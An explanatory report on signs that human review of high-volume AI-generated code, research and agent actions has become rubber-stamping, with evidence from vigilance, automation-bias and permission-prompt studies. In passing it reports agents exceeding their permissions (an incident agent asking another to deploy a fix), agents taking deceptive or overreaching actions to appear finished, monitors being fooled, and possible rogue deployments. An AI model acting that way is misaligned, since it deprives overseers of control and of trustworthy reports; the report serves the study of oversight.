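# Signs that human review of high-volume AI-generated technical work has become rubber-stamping

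## What counts as review, and when it is only nominal

In technical review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before other people rely on it. Software teams review code changes, journals and conferences review papers, and research groups review, usually less formally, the results members bring to meetings. Each review ends in a decision to approve the work, send it back or reject it. Review becomes nominal, or a rubber stamp, when these decisions hardly depend any more on whether the work is sound. The problem is much older than AI, but it has grown more pressing since AI systems began to write code, draft papers and run experiments faster than anyone can read the output.

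### What a reviewer does

In software, the unit of review is usually the pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. The reviewer sees the old lines beside the new ones and a short description of the change's purpose. The reviewer then has the harder task of working out whether the change does what the description promises, what happens on odd inputs, whether an attacker could exploit it, and whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. The answer is often in a file the change doesn't touch. Once the reviewer approves, the author can merge the change, and everyone else builds on it. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes the practice of the team behind Anthropic's programming agent and says code review has two purposes, finding problems before they ship and spreading an understanding of the code through the team.

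Most journal referees never run the experiment, so they judge whether the method could have answered the question, whether the statistics suit the data, and whether the conclusions go beyond the results. A colleague checking a result inside a laboratory can also open the analysis script, rerun it with a different random seed, and look for test questions that leaked into the training data. These checks are slow and often turn up nothing.

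An approval reduces all of this to a yes, which other people take to mean that someone looked for serious flaws and would have held the work back on finding one. An engineer who deploys an approved change is relying on what the reviewer would have done had the change been bad, and no single approval can show that.

A person's presence in the process is therefore a poor guide to whether review is real. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", without whose contribution the process produces no output, from a human "on the loop", who can stop or alter a process that runs by default. A mandatory approval on a pull request puts the reviewer in the loop, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" every time without judgement is not an overseer. Baum and Laux treat oversight as a corrective role, which requires someone prepared and able to intervene. Even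 when an attentive overseer lets an output pass, they would have stopped a defective one.

Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory human check can satisfy one EU law but not another. Article 22 of the data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording a perfunctory check can be enough. Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which a perfunctory check cannot do. In code and research, the same reviewer usually has to keep the work moving and also be willing to stop it. Baum and Laux count this as a source of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it warrants.

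### Measuring what an approval is worth

Three quantities make the "would have" measurable. The flaw rate, *p*, is the share of submitted items that contain a flaw serious enough to justify rejection. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops anyway. A sound item then wins approval with probability 1 − *f*, and a flawed one with probability 1 − *h*. The evidential value of an approval is the ratio of the two:

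P(approve | sound) / P(approve | flawed) = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)

The vertical bar means "given that the item is". By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which an approval should raise anyone's odds that the work is sound:

odds after approval = (1 − *p*) / *p* × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)

Review is nominal when this ratio is close to 1, meaning that reviewers approve flawed work almost as readily as sound work. When *h* equals *f*, the ratio is exactly 1, and approval does not change the odds that the work is sound.

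In an invented example, a team receives 1,000 pull requests, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, so *p* is 10 percent. Three reviewers each go through all 1,000.

| Reviewer | *h* | *f* | Sound items approved | Flawed items approved | Ratio | Flawed share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads closely | 80% | 5% | 855 | 20 | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| Clicks "approve" | 2% | 1% | 891 | 98 | 1.01 | 9.9% |
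| Polices style | 30% | 30% | 630 | 70 | 1.00 | 10.0% |

The close reader cuts the share of flawed work by more than three quarters, while the clicker changes almost nothing. The style reviewer sends back 300 of the 1,000 items, more than twice as many as the close reader, and may write long comments and spend an hour on each. But naming conventions have nothing to do with whether the code works, so a change this reviewer approves is exactly as likely to be flawed as one picked at random. Visible effort can mislead in automated review too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. Those rounds may have raised the catch rate a great deal or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

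The formula's single catch rate seldom describes a reviewer accurately. The same person may stop nine in ten changes that lack tests but only one in ten that rest on a mistaken assumption, so review can be real for the first fault and nominal for the second. An organisation also has to estimate *h* and *f* indirectly, because it can count approvals and rejections but cannot see which approved items were flawed.

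### Light review, earned trust and no review at all

A change merged within a minute of its submission looks suspicious but may be in order. If nobody reviewed it and the record shows that, flaws get through, but anyone who picks up the work knows they are the first to check it. Nominal review is worse in one respect. It lets through nearly the same flaws but adds a signature, and people downstream who trust the signature drop checks of their own.

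Deliberately light review is a separate case. An organisation may decide that certain changes can do little harm and reduce their review depth (how much of the work a reviewer examines and how closely). On Wang's team, a classifier sorts each pull request by risk and sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two, though some parts of the code always require a person. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check should catch it. As a guardrail, the team watches incidents and reverts (changes it later had to undo). Between June and September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the reverted share fell by more than 40 percent.

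That policy is defensible, though counting reverts misses any flaws that nobody noticed. It isn't nominal review, because it is openly stated that no person examines changes in the lowest tier, and nobody downstream assumes otherwise. The policy does depend heavily on the classifier, and it doesn't show whether people closely read the changes that do go to them.

Well-founded trust in a reliable producer is the remaining possibility, and the easiest to confuse with a rubber stamp. If only one item in a thousand is flawed, quick approval does little damage, but that reliability comes from the producer, and the reviewer's approval still adds nothing. Evidence that the flaw rate *p* is low has to come from somewhere other than the approvals, because a reviewer who passes nearly everything will produce much the same run of approvals whether one change in a hundred is flawed or one in three.

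Anthropic's security team tries to gather such evidence about its AI reviewers. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that each new reviewer starts in a shadow mode, where its comments need human approval "until trust is earned". People later check a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Clinton also describes how trust can become outdated after a model upgrade. An agent that diagnosed incidents, and had no permission to deploy repairs, messaged another AI agent on its own initiative after an upgrade and asked it to push the fix. Human reviewers caught this. The agent's record under the older model did not predict its behaviour under the new one, and the human review was useful because the reviewers were still responding to what they were shown.

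### How much there is to review

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. The figure is less misleading as a measure of reviewers' workload, since unnecessary lines take as long to read as useful ones. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

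According to Wang, the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours to read, or a full working day for 625 people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a product meant to relieve the problem, reports customers saying that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". InfoQ reports that, according to the team that builds Claude Code, nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Code review is also meant to spread understanding of the code, and it evidently does less of that now that people read less.

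Engineers at other companies report similar pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Some 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The answers are self-reported, and a vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

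A review bottleneck may be a sign that reviewers are still examining the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and differences in when those firms adopted AI tools. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This would not happen if reviewers had stopped reading the changes. But it could happen if the work contained more flaws and reviewers caught the same share of them as before, so the findings show that review at these firms still responds to the work, but not how many flaws reviewers miss.

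For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, agents did significant engineering work inside the companies and, where progress is easy to verify, completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, which is possible only where people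 do not see everything that agents do. The public account may be somewhat favourable to the companies, because they could redact material or withdraw silently, and METR admits to having held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central.

### Why safety arguments depend on it

AI companies are also handing research over to AI, including safety research. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an Anthropic measurement that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic also describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling in roughly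 a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

The usual reassurance that people remain in charge and can correct the AI's mistakes assumes that *h* is well above *f* for the errors that matter. If the ratio of *h* to *f* is near 1, the reassurance depends entirely on the AI's reliability, which the human approver was supposed to check. The errors may not all be honest mistakes, either. METR found that when agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have done so. Such work looks finished, so a reviewer who only skims it will approve it.

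AI reviewers may be able to catch errors, and the formula applies to them as it does to human reviewers. But their catch rate needs measuring too, and a reviewer built on the same model that produced the work may miss the same errors. Clinton makes the testable claim that narrowly specialised review agents avoid this problem.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, predicts that people in charge of fully automated AI research will rely on AI-generated explanations to understand it. This is a forecast, but such reliance could arise without a great leap in AI capability. Baum and Laux point out that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system being reviewed. A human reviewer who knows an experiment only through its producer's summary will approve a flawed version as readily as a sound one if the two summaries read equally well.

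## Why reviewers check less as volume and reliability rise

Reviewers rarely decide to become rubber stamps; their attention slips. Psychologists have studied the causes since the 1940s, mostly in radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists, and some of these causes grow stronger as the work under review gets better. There is also an economic argument that it is sensible to read less of a reliable producer's work.

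### Deferring to a machine's answer

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions (errors of commission), such as a proposed repair that breaks something else, and to overlook problems because the machine didn't flag them (errors of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the older experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes both to attention. People grow complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for attention, as they usually do for an engineer who also has code to write. The review found that the bias affected experts as well as novices and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

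*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested this with a language model in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups and gave everyone six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and 73.3 percent in the group with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

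These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the top diagnosis was right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants did so. But the trial was small, the cases were fictitious, and reviewers of good AI work would encounter errors far less than half the time.

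*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, accuracy dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

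Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians did better with a model's list of possible diagnoses, but biased answers removed much of the gain. All this evidence comes from medicine, where the doctor at least has to commit to an answer, while a code reviewer can approve without writing anything.

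### Long watches and rare faults

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept watch. Mackworth built a clock face whose pointer moved in small steps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and pressed a button at each double jump. After half an hour, their performance had dropped by about 10 to 15 percent, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The finding led to much shorter shifts.

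People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like, as a reviewer can with a pull request but a radar operator can't with a blip. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Cutting that share from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the proportion of missed targets from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

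In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, keeping cancer at about 1 percent of all cases. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

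In the clinic, the catch rate *h* was 70 percent and the false-alarm rate *f* was 20 percent. In the laboratory, they were 88 and 27 percent. An all-clear therefore multiplied the odds that a patient was free of cancer by only 2.7 in the clinic, compared with about 6 in the laboratory. The comparison is weaker because the settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. As Evans and colleagues argue, though, the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

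*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but they remain about as good at telling targets from everything else. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. So a reviewer who now catches far fewer flaws may still be able to recognise them. The pooled effect was large, though small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which suggests some publication bias. The effect was also larger when participants were told after every item whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

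Most of the pooled experiments set the rare condition at 2 to 5 percent, and flaws in AI-written code may well be more common than that. But reviewers look for many kinds of flaw at once, and each kind can be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A team whose changes are flawed one time in ten could likewise miss most instances of a fault that turns up once in a thousand changes.

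Some of these misses have little to do with judgement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people during searches with rare or common targets, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something met repeatedly without consequence, can also affect the act of answering. Someone who has pressed "nothing here" a hundred times may press it again before thinking. In one experiment described in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, letting people correct their last answer made the low-prevalence effect disappear, which suggests that they had noticed the target but answered too fast. Later researchers found that this option barely helped on harder searches. Reviewing code is presumably a hard search, so an "undo" button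 for approvals would probably help reviewers catch few additional flaws.

### Work that looks finished

A misspelt variable or a half-updated comment used to suggest that the author had been in a hurry, and an experienced reviewer would slow down there. Such cues are useful only if they appear more often in flawed work than in sound work. When an AI system names its variables neatly whether or not the logic is right, reviewers lose those cues and no longer know where to focus their limited attention.

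Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that human mistakes have many causes, from lapses of memory to overconfidence, and that a second person can often catch them because they think differently. A language model generates likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible. Spinellis adds that programmers working without AI cannot get far on code they do not understand, whereas a reviewer can approve a change while mistakenly believing they understand it. People commonly overestimate how well they understand things, such as how a sewing machine or a photocopier works, and realize this only when asked to explain them.

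The argument is persuasive but still mostly untested. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### The case for rational trust

So far the reviewer looks like the victim of a faulty mind. The rival account treats reduced checking as a sensible use of time. Let *L* be the cost of missing a flaw and *c* the cost of reading an item closely. A reviewer who weighs the two will read closely only when

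*p* × *L* > *c*

This assumes that close reading catches every flaw and skimming catches none. If close reading raises the catch rate only from 10 to 70 percent, the left side shrinks to 0.6 × *p* × *L*.

Suppose close reading takes 20 minutes and catches 60 percent of flaws that would otherwise take the reviewer's team ten hours each to repair. When 10 percent of items are flawed, reading one closely saves 36 minutes on average (0.6 × 0.1 × 600), which is more than the 20 minutes it takes. When the AI improves and only 1 percent are flawed, close reading saves less than four minutes per item, and the reviewer starts to skim. The better AI also produces more items to review.

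| Situation | Items | Flaw rate | Flaws submitted | Catch rate | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, close reading | 100 | 10% | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Better AI, skimming | 800 | 1% | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |
| Better AI, close reading | 800 | 1% | 8 | 70% | 2.4 |

The AI submits fewer flaws than before, but more than twice as many get through review, and that total is what affects users. The typical approved item is still better, because the flawed share of approved work falls from about 3 percent to 0.9 percent. To keep the number of missed flaws at three, reviewers would need to catch 62.5 percent of the flaws in eight times as much work. Reading all 800 items closely takes 267 hours, compared with 33 hours for the original 100.

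Whether the reviewer is making a mistake depends on who loses time to the flaws. If each flaw takes ten hours of the team's time and affects nobody else, skimming is the right choice, because eight times the output is worth seven escaped flaws. If each flaw takes 100 hours of users' time, close reading again saves 36 minutes per item and is worthwhile, but a reviewer who feels only the team's ten hours will keep skimming.

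To trust the work rationally, a reviewer also needs to know its flaw rate, but they mostly see only the flaws they catch. In the example, close reading turned up seven flaws in 100 items, while skimming turns up 0.8 in 800, or one in a thousand. The work became ten times as reliable but looks seventy times as reliable because the reviewer now misses more of the flaws. That apparent record then seems to justify even lighter reading, so a reviewer can reason correctly at every step and still trust the producer far too much.

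There is some direct evidence that people put in less effort when a tool is more reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of the predictions. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's entry on the experiment, recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI.

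A more reliable AI can lead to more errors in the final output, even when reviewers act rationally. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a worker whose effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches an AI error with probability *e* and costs the worker *e*²/2. If the worker earns a reward *R* for each correct output and the AI errs with probability *p*, the worker's best level of effort is *R* × *p*, up to a maximum of 1. With *R* at 5, a worker makes full effort when the AI errs 20 percent of the time, and no errors remain. When the AI errs 10 percent of the time, effort halves and 5 percent of the final outputs are wrong. The final error rate falls as the AI improves further, to 3.75 percent when the AI errs 5 percent of the time and just under 1 percent when it errs 1 percent of the time, but it returns to zero only if the AI stops making errors.

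The low-prevalence effect also partly fits the rational account. If a proportion *p* of items are flawed, someone who wants to minimise the total number of misses and false alarms should report a flaw only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to one. The threshold is even odds when half the items are flawed and 99 to 1 when one in a hundred is. Evans and colleagues accept that such caution is usually wise, but it suits medical screening badly, because a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. Rational trust explains the results of Mackworth's clock less well, since the double jumps were no less important after half an hour, and people don't choose to let their minds wander. Rational trust and lapses of attention both seem to play a part, so an organisation that changes only the incentives, or only the length of the working session, will address only one of them.

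### Incentives, workload and lost practice

Paying reviewers for accuracy can discourage rational skimming, but it gets expensive as the AI's error rate *p* falls, because close reading changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. Yin and colleagues prove that, for workers indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p* if pay rises linearly with accuracy. Going from 10 percent flawed to 1 percent multiplies that minimum by ten. More elaborate formulas slow the growth, but under any rule based only on observed accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. This remains true if the employer checks only a random sample of the work. Rewarding people for catching planted errors avoids the problem, because the employer then decides how often there is an error to find.

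Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains what earlier work on this problem by Bastani and Cachon means for managers. A rational firm may delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon suggest using AI with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look.

Many organisations reward speed instead. If 100 items arrive in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has less than five minutes for each, and spending longer on one leaves less time for the others. In the inequality above, a throughput target raises *c*. Rejecting work also takes effort. The reviewer must explain the objection, perhaps argue about it, and hold up a colleague who is waiting for the change, while approving the work avoids all of this at the time. So even a reviewer who has read closely and has doubts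 may approve the work, particularly if any later failure will be hard to trace to them. These pressures come from how review is organised, and none of the experiments described here measured how large they are.

Checking can also be unpleasant. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked workshop participants with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted to contribute to the grading themselves. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest why reviewers who start out checking carefully may not keep doing so.

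The slowest change is the loss of reviewing skill, which is a reasonable concern but has less evidence behind it than the other causes. People learn to recognise bad code largely by writing code and dealing with the consequences, and they do less of both when an AI writes it. In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If that resistance comes from practice, an organisation that stops providing practice will gradually lose it. However, the experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that anyone's skill declined. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about trainees who treat a model as an answer engine, but the warnings it cites come largely from viewpoint and survey papers.

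### Whether warnings, training or accountability help

The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from a model when they have had such training, but getting more out of good advice is a different skill from spotting bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

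Miyazaki tried to increase accountability by filming people while they searched, hoping that being watched would make them more willing to report rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that filming improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. In their survey of other remedies, forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and showing them in real time which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Studies disagree on whether adding a second reader helps.

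Making targets seem more common has worked best. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Falsely telling people they have missed targets also helps, though an employer could hardly do this routinely.

Becker and colleagues describe work in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like a target, rather than whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect vanished. A code reviewer could similarly be required to name the line most likely to be wrong before deciding. But someone would still have to decide whether that line is wrong, and when other researchers added this yes-or-no step to the search task, the effect returned.

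## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

A coding agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other computers, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Many products therefore make the agent ask the user for permission before taking them. Each request is a small review, but it is hard to stay attentive because the requests are frequent, almost always harmless, and interrupt someone who wants the task finished.

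### What the user sees and what a click allows

In its Manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts about similar commands, switch to an automated check, or say no. A plain yes covers one action. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) applies to every later session in the same code repository, so one click can prevent hundreds of future prompts.

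An approval prompt shows the command the agent will run, and the user has to work out what it will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little.

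How often approval prompts arrive depends on the product's settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's agent Codex. Some 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent can act freely, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user approving actions by hand. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand steps in an afternoon would prompt the user about 72 times. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

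In surveys, many developers say they approve agents' actions without close review. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a team can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review the agent's actions carefully. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were no more cautious than the rest. Of those who knew of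 one, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others.

### One dangerous command per session

How carefully people say they review is a poor measure of what they catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

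The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and its rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The company adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110, so people caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Having these testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

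The drop from 17 to 5 percent may reflect approval fatigue or differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The test environment could have biased the overall result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer with real data at risk might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the flaw in the command was obvious. The experiment also covered only one kind of flaw, so it didn't measure how often people notice a command that is slightly wrong, or one that is harmless in itself but not what they asked for.

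Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, and it reports that business users in auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The post describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still tells users to review such changes themselves.

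Data from real sessions also support the experiment's finding, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The evidence that the experiment's testers were barely reviewing is strong, but the exact share of harmful actions that developers catch at work is unknown.

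### How much an approval is worth

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and the testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough evidential ratio:

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

An approval raises the odds that a command is safe by about 12 percent. If one in 1,000 commands is dangerous, about one in 1,120 approved commands is dangerous.

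The calculation is rough because it combines two populations. The 97 percent covers every prompt that customers saw while doing their own work, while the 86.4 percent covers paid testers' responses to one planted command. The numerator should be the testers' own approval rate for harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. If that rate were 90 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.04. But the true ratio can't be much above 1.12, because even an approval rate of 100 percent would only raise it to 1.16 (1 / 0.864). For dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts, the maximum is about 1.05.

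Two smaller experiments avoid the problem by having the same people judge both good and bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by adding travel insurance to a booking. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt displayed.

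| Experiment | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (mixed populations) | 86.4% | 97% | 1.12 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.67 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40.4% | 94.1% | 2.33 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.55 |

The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original instruction and showed the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. People spent a median of 33 seconds on it, instead of 16. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from the added information. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 percent, and the further reduction from organising the facts could be due to chance.

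These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier task. Bad requests made up 39 percent of the total in one experiment and half in the other, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts in the per-action condition. A web game from a small software firm provides similar but weaker evidence. In scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, players who knew they were looking for threats missed about one in three over 40,000 one-minute plays. People can evidently tell many bad requests from good ones when they expect some bad ones and the prompt contains something they can judge.

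### Small requests and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, and interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, because a plan describes the work the way the user thinks about it, comes up rarely, and is easy to change early on. A single command, by contrast, may make sense only to someone who has followed the commands before it.

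Yet the size of the unit could produce the same contrast without any difference in attention. Suppose each step has a 3 percent chance of containing something the user would refuse, and a plan bundles 16 independent steps. The share of plans with at least one objectionable step is then

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

A user who read everything equally well would reject 3 percent of the steps and 39 percent of the plans. Users may also reject many of them because they prefer another approach, rather than because they have found a danger. Anthropic's testers never saw a dangerous plan, so the share they would catch is unknown.

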